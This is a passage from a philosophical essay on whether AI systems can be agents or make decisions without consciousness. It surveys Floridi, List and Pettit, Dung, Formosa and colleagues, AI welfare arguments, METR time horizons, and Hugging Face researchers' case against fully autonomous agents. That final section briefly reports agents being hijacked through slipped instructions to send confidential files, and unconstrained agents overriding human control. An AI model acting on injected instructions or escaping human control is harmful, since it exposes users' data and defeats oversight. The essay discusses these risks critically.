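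Harari makes a similar argument in *Nexus* (2024). He thinks people confuse intelligence, which he defines as the ability to attain goals, with consciousness, the ability to have feelings such as pain and pleasure. Bacteria and plants apparently feel nothing, he writes, but they gather information, make choices and follow strategies for finding food. Human bodies also do many things, such as releasing adrenaline, without conscious decisions. He concludes that computers can also make decisions without feeling anything.

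The adrenaline example gives his argument little support. A surge of adrenaline, like the spasm in the arm, happens in a person and is not something the person does. Bacteria are a better example. The gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* swims straight for about a second, then tumbles and sets off in a random new direction. As it swims, it uses a chemical record on its receptors to compare the sugar concentration with that of a few seconds earlier. If the sugar is increasing, it tumbles less often, so its runs last longer when they happen to lead towards food, and over many runs it reaches the food.

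A bacterium swimming toward sugar and a thermostat are both controlled by feedback loops, so a sceptic could deny that the bacterium is any more an agent than the thermostat. Calling the bacterium's output a "choice" doesn't settle the question. But the bacterium uses the sugar to rebuild itself, including the loop that found the sugar, while a thermostat gets nothing from a warm room. People who count bacteria as agents and thermostats as machines usually rely on that difference, which has nothing to do with conscious experience.

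### Companies

Companies and other organised groups make decisions, but hardly anyone thinks a company has feelings beyond those of its members. In *Group Agency* (2011), the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argued that some groups are agents in their own right. On their account, an agent has states that represent how things are, states that motivate it, and the capacity to act on both. They used a puzzle about voting to show that a group's judgements can differ from those of its members.

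Suppose three directors have agreed that their company should build a factory only if demand is high enough and the site is safe.

| | Is demand high enough? | Is the site safe? | Should the company build? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Director B | Yes | No | No |
| Director C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the board adopts the majority view on every question, the company contradicts itself. It would hold that demand is high enough, that the site is safe, and that these are the only conditions for building, but also that it should not build. To stay consistent, the board can vote only on the two conditions and let the results decide whether to build. The company will then build, although two of its three directors think it shouldn't. List and Pettit take such cases to show that nobody can work out a group's judgment on a question just by counting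 its members' views on it. List later argued that groups of this kind are not conscious.

Searle would not have accepted this as a counterexample, because he located collective intentions in the heads of the individual members. Every judgment the company makes also passes through conscious people at some stage, whereas Harari said at Davos that an AI could do without them. If List and Pettit are right, an agent need not itself be conscious, but their companies do not show that there could be agents where nobody is conscious.

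### Three criteria without a mind

In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004), Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders proposed criteria for agency that do not refer to minds. They argued that whether something is an agent depends on the level of abstraction, which is the set of features an observer chooses to consider. If the observer records only whether a thing starts a change in its surroundings, an earthquake is as much an agent as a human being (Floridi, *The Ethics of Information*, 2013). Floridi and Sanders therefore add three features for the observer to consider.

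Their definitions borrow from computer science the idea of a system that moves from state to state by a rule. In symbols:

next state = f(current state, input)

where f is the transition rule. The three criteria are then:

- Interactivity: the system and its environment can act on each other. Inputs can change the system's state, and the system can change things outside it.
- Autonomy: the system can change its state without a direct response to an input.
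- Adaptability: the system's interactions can change f, the rule by which it changes state.

Autonomy in this sense is modest. A pendulum has it, because it keeps swinging when nothing touches it. In Floridi's illustration, the observer has only a typical video camera and about thirty seconds:

| Interactive | Autonomous | Adaptable | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | Rock |
| No | Yes | No | Pendulum |
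| No | Yes | Yes | Solar system |
| Yes | No | No | Postbox |
| Yes | No | Yes | Thermostat |
| Yes | Yes | No | Juggernaut |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | A human being |

The thermostat is probably in the wrong row. A few pages later, Floridi describes a hospital thermostat as neither autonomous nor adaptable. This fits his definitions better, because a thermostat's switching rule doesn't change with the weather.

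His most detailed example is MENACE, a machine for playing noughts and crosses that the British computer scientist Donald Michie made from matchboxes. It has 304 boxes, one for each position it may face, and each box holds coloured beads that stand for the possible moves. On each of MENACE's turns, the operator finds the box for the current position and draws a bead at random. If MENACE loses, the operator removes the bead for each move it played, so those moves become less likely. After a draw, the operator adds one more bead of the same colour for each move, and after a win, three more. After enough games, MENACE no longer loses.

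Floridi looks at MENACE at three levels of abstraction. Someone who watches a single game sees that it is interactive and autonomous but can't tell whether it adapts. Someone who watches a whole tournament sees its play improve, so it meets all three criteria and is an agent. But someone who can also see the boxes and read the instructions finds that the rule is always "draw a bead from the right box, then add or remove beads", and only the number of beads varies. At this level, the beads count as part of the machine's state, so MENACE isn't adaptable and isn't an agent.

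The same goes for the coffee machine that learns when its owner wants an espresso. Its weights change every morning, but the procedure for changing them stays as the programmer wrote it. The machine will seem adaptable to an owner who cannot see the weights, but it may not seem so to an engineer who can. The criteria are therefore awkward for Harari, because he can use them to call a learning machine an agent without settling anything about consciousness, but its makers can also use them to truthfully deny that it is an agent.

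Floridi says that people choose a level of abstraction for a purpose and have to justify that purpose, so he doesn't consider all levels equally good. Lucas (2012), in *Levels of Abstraction and Morality*, objects that no level is natural, and that the one Floridi and Sanders choose for moral agents is too artificial and too simple. Timaite and Castelle (2025), in *Agents Without Agency*, see agency as something that people assign in social interaction. They suggest that convincing the public that AI models are agents can shift blame away from the companies that make them.

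Another complaint is that the criteria omit goals, as *Exploring Agentic Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) notes. Floridi answers that a goal condition would be easy to add and that many machines would meet it. He also argues against requiring intentions, on the grounds that an observer has no guaranteed access to anyone's mental states and an analysis should rest on what people can observe. That argument is weak. Nobody could detect bacteria in 1600, but they still caused plague. If intentions make behaviour into action, the difficulty of detecting them means only that people will sometimes be unsure who is acting.

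### The octopus's tentacle

*From AI to Octopi and Back*, by Giacomo Figà-Talamanca, raises a different objection to the three criteria, which is that an octopus tentacle meets them but is plainly not an agent. About three-fifths of an octopus's nervous system is in its tentacles. A tentacle distinguishes food from other things by touch and chemistry and reacts without involving the brain, so it is interactive. It stores patterns of movement that it has probably acquired through use, so it is adaptable. When an octopus brings food to its mouth, the tentacle has to bend at the right points, and researchers found in 2015 that the tentacle's own nerves determine where. Even a severed tentacle keeps its reflexes for up to three hours. Figà-Talamanca therefore counts it as autonomous too.

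The severed tentacle is a weaker example of autonomy than it looks. Floridi and Sanders define autonomy as changing state without a stimulus, and a reflex is a response to a stimulus, even when the brain isn't involved. But a tentacle that runs through a stored sequence of movements does change state internally, so it probably meets the definition, as even a pendulum does.

Figà-Talamanca thinks the tentacle isn't an agent because it lacks what he calls functional unity, which requires an agent to both generate and pursue its goals. The tentacle pursues goals that the brain generates, and the brain can't pursue them alone, so only the whole octopus is an agent. He adds that an observer can recognise a movement as fetching only because the food ends up at the octopus's mouth. If a severed tentacle made the same movement, it might look like pointless twitching. He argues that AI systems are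 in the same position. A self-driving car that changes its route is driving somewhere only because a passenger wanted to go there, and without the passenger it is just processing information about roads.

One could object that a sailor's actions also make full sense only as part of sailing the ship. Figà-Talamanca replies that an observer can still see that each sailor is doing something on purpose, such as steering or giving an order, whereas a compass's behaviour has a purpose only in relation to its user. He says AI systems are like the compass in this respect, but at least some of them are not. Someone who sees only a chess program's moves can tell that it is protecting its queen, without knowing who started the game or why. His requirement that an agent generate its own goals is harder to dismiss, and it does not depend on consciousness. He says that functional unity, in theory, requires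 neither volition nor intentionality.

### Agents that maintain themselves

Theories that start from living things develop further the requirement that goals come from within. *Defining Agency* (2009), an influential paper by Xabier Barandiaran, Ezequiel Di Paolo and Marieke Rohde, requires an agent to be a distinct individual, to be the source of its own actions, and to act by a norm that comes from its own organisation. In the basic case the norm is survival. A bacterium qualifies, whether or not it feels anything, because it keeps itself in existence by swimming towards sugar. A thermostat doesn't, because nothing in its own organisation makes 20 °C better for it than 5 °C.

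This explains what the tentacle and most AI lack. Figà-Talamanca reports the biologist Johannes Jaeger's argument that even the simplest organisms act to maintain the processes that produce them, while AI systems do not. He considers an apparent counterexample, a self-driving car whose program takes it to a filling station when it runs low on fuel. He answers that the program preserves the car, and preserves itself only because it depends on the car. *Transforming Agency* (Barandiaran and Almendros, 2024) applies this approach to language models such as ChatGPT and concludes that they are not autonomous agents, because their own activity does not produce them and their norms and goals come from elsewhere. In *Enactive artificial intelligence*, Froese similarly thinks robotics needs to take the roots of agency in living organisms seriously.

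Organism-based accounts have their own difficult cases. A soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save his friends acts deliberately, but he does not maintain himself by doing so. Defenders can reply that he is still the kind of thing that maintains itself, or that people acquire other norms besides survival. They then have to explain why an artificial system could not acquire norms without starting from survival. Even on these accounts, a machine that repaired its own parts and obtained its own energy in order to keep going might qualify as an agent, whether or not it felt anything.

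### Agency without intelligence

Floridi (2023) later went further in *AI as Agency Without Intelligence*, arguing that language models do not think, reason or understand, but can do statistically, by working on the form of texts, what people do by grasping their meaning. He finds the common comparison with parrots only partly helpful, mainly because the models combine material in new ways rather than just repeating it. In his view, people have separated the ability to act successfully from the need to be intelligent. He says a sea wave also makes a difference to the world but, unlike an artificial agent, can't learn to make a better one. Earlier cultures, he adds, would have attributed that ability to animals or spirits. *Artificial Intelligence is Not Intelligent*, the Moritz College of Law's notice for one of his later lectures, describes systems that act effectively without any understanding,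 intention or genuine reasoning.

Floridi supported the thesis with an error by ChatGPT, which failed to answer "Laura" when asked for the name of Laura's mother's only daughter. But he noted himself that developers soon correct such errors, so a thesis about the absence of understanding cannot depend on them. It has to hold even for a system that always answers correctly, as in the Chinese room thought experiment.

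Striano observes in *Can artificial agents act?* that whether solving problems amounts to intelligence probably depends on how one defines intelligence. Harari defines it as the ability to attain goals, so for him successful agency without intelligence would be a contradiction. Floridi means something closer to understanding. Both believe that machines act and do not feel, and they could agree on the facts about any particular system but disagree on whether to call it intelligent.

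*Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency* disputes both parts of Floridi's description. It does not accept that language models lack intelligence, but it doubts that they are agents, and it proposes calling a system an agent only if something can be "up to" it. *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026) presents agency as central to the development of intelligence in natural and artificial systems. On that view, the two are unlikely to stay separate for long. Instead of a single verdict, Dung (2025), in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, gives each system a profile on five dimensions: how goal-directed it is, how autonomous it is, how directly it affects the world, how well it plans ahead and whether it acts for reasons. Consciousness is not one of the five, though someone who agrees with Searle could argue that acting for reasons requires it.

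### Moral agents

Being an agent is different from being morally responsible, though many people who say that a machine can't be an agent may mean that nobody could blame it. A moral agent is usually something that can be responsible for what it does. A cat that hunts mice is an agent, but it isn't responsible for their deaths. *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence* (2024) makes the same distinction for machines, allowing that people might regard an AI as an intentional agent without holding it morally responsible.

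Floridi and Sanders use "moral agent" more broadly. Floridi imagines two entities, H and W, recorded by a hospital security camera. Both monitor a patient, make flexible decisions and revise their methods after successes and failures. H kills the patient and W cures her. One is a human and the other is a program, but the recording doesn't show which is which. Floridi concludes that both are moral agents, since both can cause moral good or evil. He concedes that praising or blaming a program would be ridiculous, so he calls it accountable, as the source of the harm or benefit, but not responsible. He describes this as "mindless morality".

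*Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* responds by considering the counterparts of H and W from the designer's point of view. If a fixed table controls an artificial agent's behavior and the agent cannot modify it, a designer who can see the table will not mistake the agent for a human being. The paper concludes that such an agent is not a moral agent and that its designer is fully responsible for what it does. This conclusion applies only to fixed tables, and agents that rewrite their own tables are harder cases.

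The philosopher Kenneth Himma argued in 2009 that every element of moral agency presupposes consciousness. A moral agent has to choose freely and know right from wrong, and he thought both require inner experience. He left open whether machines could become conscious, and therefore whether they could become moral agents. Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford, concluded more firmly in *Moral Zombies* (2021) that algorithms are not moral agents. She compared them to the zombies of philosophy, imaginary creatures that behave just like people but experience nothing. She argued that understanding what it means to hurt someone requires knowing what pain is like, and that an algorithm that feels nothing can have "values" only as items on a list, perhaps with numerical weights.

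Véliz's argument is more plausible for some wrongs than for others. A person born without the ability to feel physical pain can still know that it is wrong to burn somebody, though she presumably knows other kinds of suffering. It is also hard to see what feelings would add to the knowledge that forging a signature is wrong. But even if Himma and Véliz are right, they have shown only that a thing without experience can't be to blame. Harari's claim that AI makes decisions could still be true, because something can make decisions without being blameworthy, as a cat does.

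### Whether agency could give a machine interests

A moral patient is something whose interests count morally for their own sake. Most babies and animals are moral patients without being moral agents. They are usually considered moral patients because they can suffer, which would mean that a machine that felt nothing had no interests to protect. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024), by Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and colleagues, argued that agency might be another basis for being a moral patient. The paper's "robust agency" requires much more than feedback. A system must have beliefs, desires and intentions, as in Sebo's intentional agency, and perhaps also be able to revise them for reasons.

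Long, Sebo and colleagues make the moral claim that robust agency might be enough to make something a moral patient, even without consciousness. They also make the factual claim that certain kinds of planning, reasoning and action selection might be enough for robust agency, and that AI systems might have them in the near future. They do not say that either claim is certain or that any existing system is a moral patient, but they consider the possibility realistic enough for AI companies to start preparing for it.

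A common argument for the moral part is that people can be harmed in ways they never experience. If a man's friends secretly despise him and he dies believing that they loved him, his life has arguably gone worse than he thought, because he wanted real friends and did not have them. On that view, how well a life goes depends on whether people get what they want, so a system with real desires could fare well or badly too. Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini argued along these lines in *AI Wellbeing* (2025) that some software agents built on language models plausibly have beliefs and desires, and that several leading theories of wellbeing therefore imply that these agents have wellbeing. The obvious reply is that the man was conscious, even if not of his friends' contempt, and that unfelt harms may count only for beings that can feel something.

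This reply needs a reason why feeling *something* should make such a difference. Suppose two systems have the same plans and projects, but one also hears a faint, constant hum that it neither likes nor dislikes. It seems odd that thwarting those projects would harm only the system that hears the hum. Someone who thinks consciousness is required can answer that only pleasant or unpleasant feelings count, or that projects matter only when their owner experiences them as mattering. On either answer, being conscious would not be enough.

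In *Preserving the Normative Significance of Sentience* (2024), Leonard Dung defended the importance of sentience, the capacity for conscious experience, against two arguments aimed at physicalists, who believe that consciousness is a physical process. The first is that a physical process may have no sharp boundary, so in some cases there would be no fact about whether a creature is sentient, whereas moral status seems to need one. Dung replied that physicalists have to accept only a limited amount of such vagueness, and that moral status can tolerate it. The second argument, from the philosopher François Kammerer, is that introspection may mislead people about consciousness, in which case they should not trust their sense that it matters. Dung replied that physicalism gives no reason to expect introspection to be unreliable about whether consciousness matters.

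If Dung is right, sentience matters morally, but other things may matter too. His view is compatible with that of Long, Sebo and colleagues if there are two independent ways to become a moral patient. Floridi offers an even broader view, that everything that exists has some minimal worth, which other concerns can override. A machine would then have a small moral claim simply because it exists, as a stone does, whether or not it is an agent.

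Companies are the hardest test for the idea that agency alone is enough for moral concern. If List and Pettit are right, a company can have beliefs and goals, notice that they conflict and revise them, which is much of what robust agency seems to require. But when a company closes and all its employees find better jobs, few people think anyone has been wronged. Those who would extend moral concern to unconscious AI agents have to explain what such agents have that the company lacks, or accept that the company deserved moral concern too.

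## Deciding for itself: what autonomy means

If something can act without feeling anything, Harari may be right that AI makes decisions by itself. Whether he is right depends on what "by itself" means and what counts as a decision.

### Three meanings of "by itself"

A heater on a timer is autonomous in the weakest of three common senses, because it runs without an operator. Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, use a slightly stricter version, which they call basic machine autonomy. A computer has it if it can follow a complex algorithm in response to its surroundings without anyone giving it input at the time, as a self-driving car can but a remote-controlled car can't. The American military uses the same kind of definition for an autonomous weapon, which is one that can select and attack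 targets without further human intervention once activated. Floridi and Sanders's definition of autonomy is looser still, since a pendulum meets it.

Russell and Norvig use "autonomy" differently. As Dung reports their view, a system is more autonomous the more it relies on what it learns about the world and the less it relies on knowledge its designer put in. For example, one robot vacuum cleaner might have a floor plan loaded at the factory, while another wanders at random until it has learned a map of the room. Both run without an operator, but only the second can cope with a flat its designer never saw. This matters to Dung because a designer who builds in most of a system's responses still largely controls what it does.

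The most demanding sense of autonomy goes back to Immanuel Kant, for whom it meant governing oneself by rules one has given oneself. Kant had in mind rules that reason would require of anybody, so "setting one's own goals" is a looser modern version of his idea. For example, a woman who grew up on a cattle farm, expecting to run it, may come to think that it is wrong to kill animals for food and sell the herd. She has changed her goal. The vacuum cleaner with the learned map can find a better route to the dust under the sofa, but it can't change its goal of removing the dust.

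In *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024) treat autonomy as authenticity, which demands more than running unattended but less than Kant's version of autonomy. They avoid Kant's version because they think it requires some form of consciousness. An agent's action is authentic if it relates back to what that individual has experienced and learned, as when a particular cat has developed a liking for pushing glasses off tables. In their view, a single-celled organism does not act authentically, because its reactions seem to depend entirely on what kind of organism it is.

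### What makes a selection a decision

A coin sorter selects a slot for each coin by rolling it along a rail until it drops through the first one that is wide enough, but nobody would say that the machine decided where the coin should go. In *Agency in Humans and AI*, the computer scientist Joyce Chai and the philosopher Peter Railton list capacities that the sorter lacks, namely representing the behaviours available to it, assigning each an expected value, and selecting one based on those values or some other criterion. This suggests defining a decision as a choice between options that depends on the system's representation of what would follow from them, so that the system would have chosen differently if the represented outcomes had been different.

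The usual way to calculate the value of an option is

EV(action) = Σ P(outcome | action) × V(outcome)

which multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results. Take the coffee machine that has worked out a probability of 0.68 that its tired owner wants an espresso. Suppose it stores a value of 3 for a cup the owner wants and −1 for a cup that goes down the sink. Brewing is then worth 0.68 × 3 − 0.32 × 1, or 1.72, and doing nothing is worth 0, so it brews. If the owner hates waste and changes the −1 to −7, brewing is worth −0.2 and the machine waits.

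A simpler machine might have just one instruction, to brew whenever the probability is above 0.25. With the original values it would behave identically, because the expected value of brewing is zero at 0.25. But an engineer weighed those values in advance. The simpler machine has no representation of a wasted cup, so the owner can change only the cut-off. Unless the owner changes it, the machine will keep wasting coffee.

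Psychologists make a similar distinction between goal-directed and habitual control. A rat learns to press a lever for food, and experimenters then make the food unpleasant to it. If the rat stops pressing, its behavior was goal-directed, guided by the value of the food. If it keeps pressing, it is acting out of habit, having learned only that pressing is good. Dung notes that habits still reflect preferences, but he reserves the higher level of goal-directedness for systems that work out what to do from the outcomes of their actions.

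By this definition a thermostat doesn't decide, since it represents only the current temperature, not what the boiler would do to it. A chess program that compares the positions its moves would lead to does decide, even if a programmer wrote every line. So does a recommendation algorithm that estimates how long a user would watch each of a thousand videos and shows the one with the highest estimate. Harari's premise that AI makes decisions is therefore true of some quite old and simple software, though in a modest sense that doesn't require the system to form an intention or know that it is choosing.

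Language models are harder to classify. A model gives every possible next token a probability, but these probabilities don't estimate what will happen if it outputs a given token. However, an AI agent may write out two ways of repairing a program, predict that one will break something else, and choose the other. That looks like a decision, though the written prediction may not have caused the choice. One could test this by changing the prediction and seeing whether the agent still makes the same choice.

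### Whether software can decide if it is deterministic

Rainer Rehak, of the Weizenbaum Institute in Berlin, denies in *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise* that any existing AI system decides anything. Part of his case concerns determinism, and one can set it out like this:

1. A system decides only if it could have done something else.
2. A program always gives the same output from the same state and input.
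3. Where its output does vary, it varies because developers built in random numbers.
4. Neither a fixed output nor a random one is the system's own decision.
5. Therefore programs decide nothing.

Premises 2 and 3 are roughly true, but premise 3 matters less than it seems to. A chatbot's answers vary mainly because the software picks each token at random according to the model's probabilities. The developers chose to pick tokens this way, but they didn't choose the probabilities, which come from the weights. If the model gives one token a probability of 97 per cent, the randomness will rarely change anything.

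Premise 1 is ambiguous. "Could have done something else" may mean that the system could have acted differently with every detail of the situation the same, or that it would have acted differently if its reasons had been different. The second is true of the coffee machine that stops brewing when waste becomes costly. Determinism rules out only the first. Compatibilist philosophers think that human choice, too, requires only the second.

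They have a strong reason to think so. A human brain is a physical system too. Either its earlier states and its surroundings determine what it does next, or some of what it does is random, perhaps because of chance events in its cells. A chance event in a neuron doesn't make a choice the person's own, just as a random number doesn't make an output the program's own. If premise 4 is true of everything, nobody has ever decided anything, and the argument no longer distinguishes people from software.

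The British philosopher Helen Steward, whose work Maud van Lier draws on in *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency*, rejects that dilemma. She holds that agency is incompatible with universal determinism. For Steward, something is "up to" an agent if the agent settles what happens and it needn't have happened. An animal has to eat, but it settles when, by what route and how fast. She thinks determinism is probably false because so many animals plainly do this. Van Lier finds this convincing but points out that it rests on intuition and logic rather than conclusive evidence. On Steward's view, adding a random number generator wouldn't make a computer an agent, because the generator would settle the matter instead of the system.

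The comparison with people also fails in two ways. Engineers build computers to be repeatable, and someone who saves a program's exact state can run it again and watch it do the same thing. Nobody can return a person to an earlier state, so human determinism remains a conjecture. Rehak considers the second difference more important. Physical causes shaped the brain, but no one designed it to get a particular result, whereas developers build software for a purpose and alter it when it fails to serve that purpose. He takes this as a sign that the software is a tool. But this objection is about the developers' role, and it would be just as strong if the hardware were indeterministic.

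### Whether a decision counts if somebody else set the goal

Formosa and colleagues press this complaint directly. They require three things of a fully autonomous agent: that it can generate, modify and prioritise its own goals, that it has a genuine choice, and that it can reflect critically on its values and revise them. For genuine choice they borrow an example from the philosopher Joseph Raz, a man trapped in a pit who can drink a drop of water now or later. He has options, but such poor ones that he is hardly directing his own life. The part of their argument about goals has these steps:

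1. An autonomous agent sets its own goals.
2. An AI system's goals come from its programming, its training and its users.
3. It cannot critically examine those goals and replace them.
4. Therefore it is not an autonomous agent.

Premise 1 can't mean that all of an agent's goals must originate with the agent, or no human being would qualify. Nobody chose to feel hunger, to fear heights or to love their children. Those drives evolved, and parents and schools added others. The requirement would also lead to a regress, because someone who picks a goal for a reason must already care about something that makes it a good reason. If she picked that for a reason too, she must have cared about something else before it, and at some point she has to start from something she didn't choose.

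Formosa and colleagues know that people's values have outside sources, and they mainly want an agent to be able to step back from its values. People do this when they fast, use contraception or leave the religion they grew up in. The argument therefore depends mainly on premise 3, which is less certain than premise 2. Chatbots already refuse some requests and can produce criticism of their own instructions. Formosa and colleagues would answer that the standards behind the refusal also came from training. They compare current AI systems to people raised under strong oppressive socialisation, whose values others have imposed on them.

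Formosa and colleagues may concede more than they want with that comparison. A woman whose family has taught her that she must always obey her husband may lack full autonomy, but she is still an agent who makes decisions all day. If AI systems are like her, they could still be agents even though they fall short of Kant's standard. Formosa and colleagues deny that AI systems are even basic agents, because the systems only optimise outcomes that somebody else specified. Yet their model of a basic agent is a bacterium, which never chose survival as a goal and cannot reconsider it.

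The bacterium and the chatbot must then differ in where their goals came from and whom those goals serve. The comparison with humans fails here, because evolution had no purpose in giving us ours. A company trains a model for a purpose and can retrain it if that purpose changes, much as a driver resets a cruise control. Parents also have purposes for their children, but they can't reset a grown-up daughter's goals. An AI system's goals were given to it, as ours were to us, but they also remain under somebody else's control. This makes the system less independent, though it may still decide how to reach those goals.

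In *Agency in Humans and AI*, Chai and Railton write that people mostly specify the goals of current AI agents, which are free to choose only sub-goals and plans. They add that the idea of agency doesn't require this arrangement. For Steward, too, an animal that settles only how it does things counts as an agent, and more advanced agents like us may also settle more of what they do.

Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil think many machines don't even decide how they act. They say that neither a Mars rover nor AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, decides whether or how it explores. That is too strong a claim about the rovers, since the most recent one plots its own path around rocks when NASA lets it, though its engineers wrote the method it uses to compare paths. A self-driving laboratory, in which an AI system generates hypotheses and designs experiments for a robot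 to run, leaves more decisions to the machine, and van Lier can't say whether to call that autonomy or high-level automation.

### Agency as a profile

Many of these disagreements come from asking for a yes-or-no answer. Dung proposes a five-part profile, and it may be impossible to say from two systems' profiles which has more agency overall.

Goal-directedness ranges from holding a state steady against disturbances to calculating the value of outcomes. Autonomy begins when a system acts unprompted, and increases with learning. Efficacy is the power to affect the world without anyone else's help, and it is lowest when a person must read the system's output and do the work. To plan, a system must have learned that some results are worth having only because they lead to others. Dung proposes that a system that acts for reasons has beliefs and can reflect on its reasons, endorse them or give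 them up.

Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel draw up "agentic profiles" using four dimensions: autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. According to the summary in The Living Library, the profiles are meant to help developers, policymakers and the public govern different kinds of agents, from narrow assistants to general-purpose systems. This purpose explains their choice of dimensions, because a regulator needs to know how many kinds of work a system can do, which Dung leaves out, and has less use for a theory of reasons.

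The table combines the two schemes for three familiar systems. Planning and goal complexity share a row because a goal with many parts requires planning. The ratings are rough judgements, not measurements.

| | Thermostat | Chat model | AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | Minimal: corrects the temperature but represents no outcomes | Low: its answers fit the aim of being helpful, but it pursues nothing between messages | Medium: tries another method when a step fails |
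| Autonomy | Low: switches by itself but learns nothing | Low: has learned a great deal but waits for a prompt | Medium: needs a task, then runs for many steps and uses what it finds |
| Efficacy | High in one tiny area: runs a real boiler with nobody's help | Very low: outputs text that a person has to act on | Medium: changes files and sends messages, but seldom moves physical things |
| Planning and goal complexity | None: reacts to the present reading | Some: can write a plan but not carry it out | Medium: orders its steps and revises them, less reliably on long tasks |
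| Acting for reasons | None: has no reasons to reflect on | Disputed: states reasons, which may not be what caused the answer | Disputed: runs on the same kind of model |
| Generality | Very low: does one job | High: handles almost any subject in text | High: limited by the programs and files it can use |

The thermostat rates higher than the chat model on efficacy because it can turn on a boiler and the chat model can't. Dung's scheme shows such differences well, and it explains why people who have different systems in mind misunderstand each other when they discuss "AI". Adding the ratings up would be a mistake, because there is no basis for deciding how much planning is equal to a given amount of efficacy.

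Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil object that a profile doesn't show when a system has become an agent. They think people need to know this because we trust agents, whereas we only rely on machines, and we may drop safeguards around something we trust. They concluded in 2024 that language models weren't agents yet. But classifying a system as an agent or a machine can hide what people need to know about it. Someone deciding whether to let a system send payments should consider its efficacy and error rate, whether or not it counts as an agent.

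### How long AI agents work unaided

The best-known measure of what AI agents can do without help is the time horizon, which METR, a nonprofit organisation that tests AI models, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). METR has skilled people attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long the successful ones take. AI agents then attempt the same tasks, and METR fits a curve to show how their success falls as the human time rises. In a simple form the curve is

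p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the time a task takes a person, β says how steeply success falls, and h is the 50 per cent time horizon, the length of task at which the agent succeeds half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* puts h at about 2 hours and 17 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5, which came out in August 2025. If β were 1, that agent would succeed four times in five on tasks that take a person 34 minutes. On tasks of roughly two hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

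METR's time horizon measures how difficult tasks are by how many hours they take people. Many readers misunderstand the name, but METR states that the horizon is not the length of time an agent can act autonomously. Agents that succeed at a task are usually several times faster than people.

Time horizons have grown quickly. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) was METR's next update, published that November. It included much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review. Horizons had been doubling about every four months, and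 some capabilities were still improving exponentially. But when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff judged none of the designs useful.

The trend in AI time horizons is more robust than the individual estimates. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that allowing for uncertainty in the human times changed the doubling time by less than 10 per cent, while counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47 per cent. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

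Agents do worse in ordinary work. In *Research acceleration*, OpenAI estimates that in October 2026 its agents completed on their own 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure was 35 per cent. The agents managed 79 per cent of the work of monitoring training runs but only 25 per cent of writing code for the systems that run finished models. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from such data that METR's chart badly overstates what AI can do in practice. The two measures aren't directly comparable, since METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, while a researcher's tasks depend on months of background. OpenAI's figures are probably a better guide to how long an agent can work without a colleague stepping in, though the company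 is reporting on its own product.

Even a horizon of a month would be evidence only that a system can run without an operator. An agent that debugs a large program has to respond to what it finds, but the score doesn't show how much it worked out during the task and how much it had already learned in training. METR also writes the task and decides what counts as success, so an agent could do a year's work without ever having a goal of its own.

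### The case against fully autonomous agents

Margaret Mitchell and three colleagues at the AI company Hugging Face argue in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* that the more control people give an agent, the greater the risks to people. They distinguish five levels by what the model controls. At the first level, a program merely displays the model's output. At the second, the model chooses between two branches of a program, and at the third, it picks which function to run and with what inputs. At the fourth, a multi-step agent also controls what to do next and whether to continue. At the fifth, a fully autonomous agent writes and runs new code, beyond any constraints that people set beforehand.

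Mitchell and her colleagues argue in part that errors accumulate. A chatbot's factual error misleads a reader, who may notice it, but an agent may choose the wrong program because of the same error, feed the result into the next step and finish far from what anyone wanted. Outsiders can also hijack an agent by slipping it instructions, for instance to send them confidential files. People who trust the system too much will be slow to notice either problem. Mitchell and her colleagues worry most about physical safety, and they think an agent free to write and run any code could override human control altogether.

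They accept that autonomy has benefits, since an agent that needs less guidance can help more and save more time. They conclude that semi-autonomous systems, over which people keep some control, offer a better balance. They also see no established philosophical argument that agency in machines is good in itself, which might have offset the added risk.

Mitchell and her colleagues' argument is strongest where a person would have time to step in. As Chai and Railton point out, a driverless car has to brake before anyone could approve it. Requiring approval would make the car more dangerous. The top level of autonomy is also hard to define. Many coding agents now routinely write and run new code, usually within limits on which files and networks they can reach. Whether they are fully autonomous in Mitchell's sense depends on how well those limits hold rather than on who wrote the code. In the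 short program that illustrates this level, the new code still answers a user's request, so an agent could be as dangerous as Mitchell and her colleagues fear while pursuing a goal that somebody else gave it.

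## Learning: the line between a trained and a pre-programmed machine

Harari does not count his plain coffee machine as AI because it learns nothing new. Fred Dretske went further and held that nothing could act unless it had learned. He also explained what mental states are about by what they come to indicate through learning. If he was right that action requires learning, a machine that only follows its makers' rules is never an agent, however well it pursues a goal.

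### Dretske's three conditions

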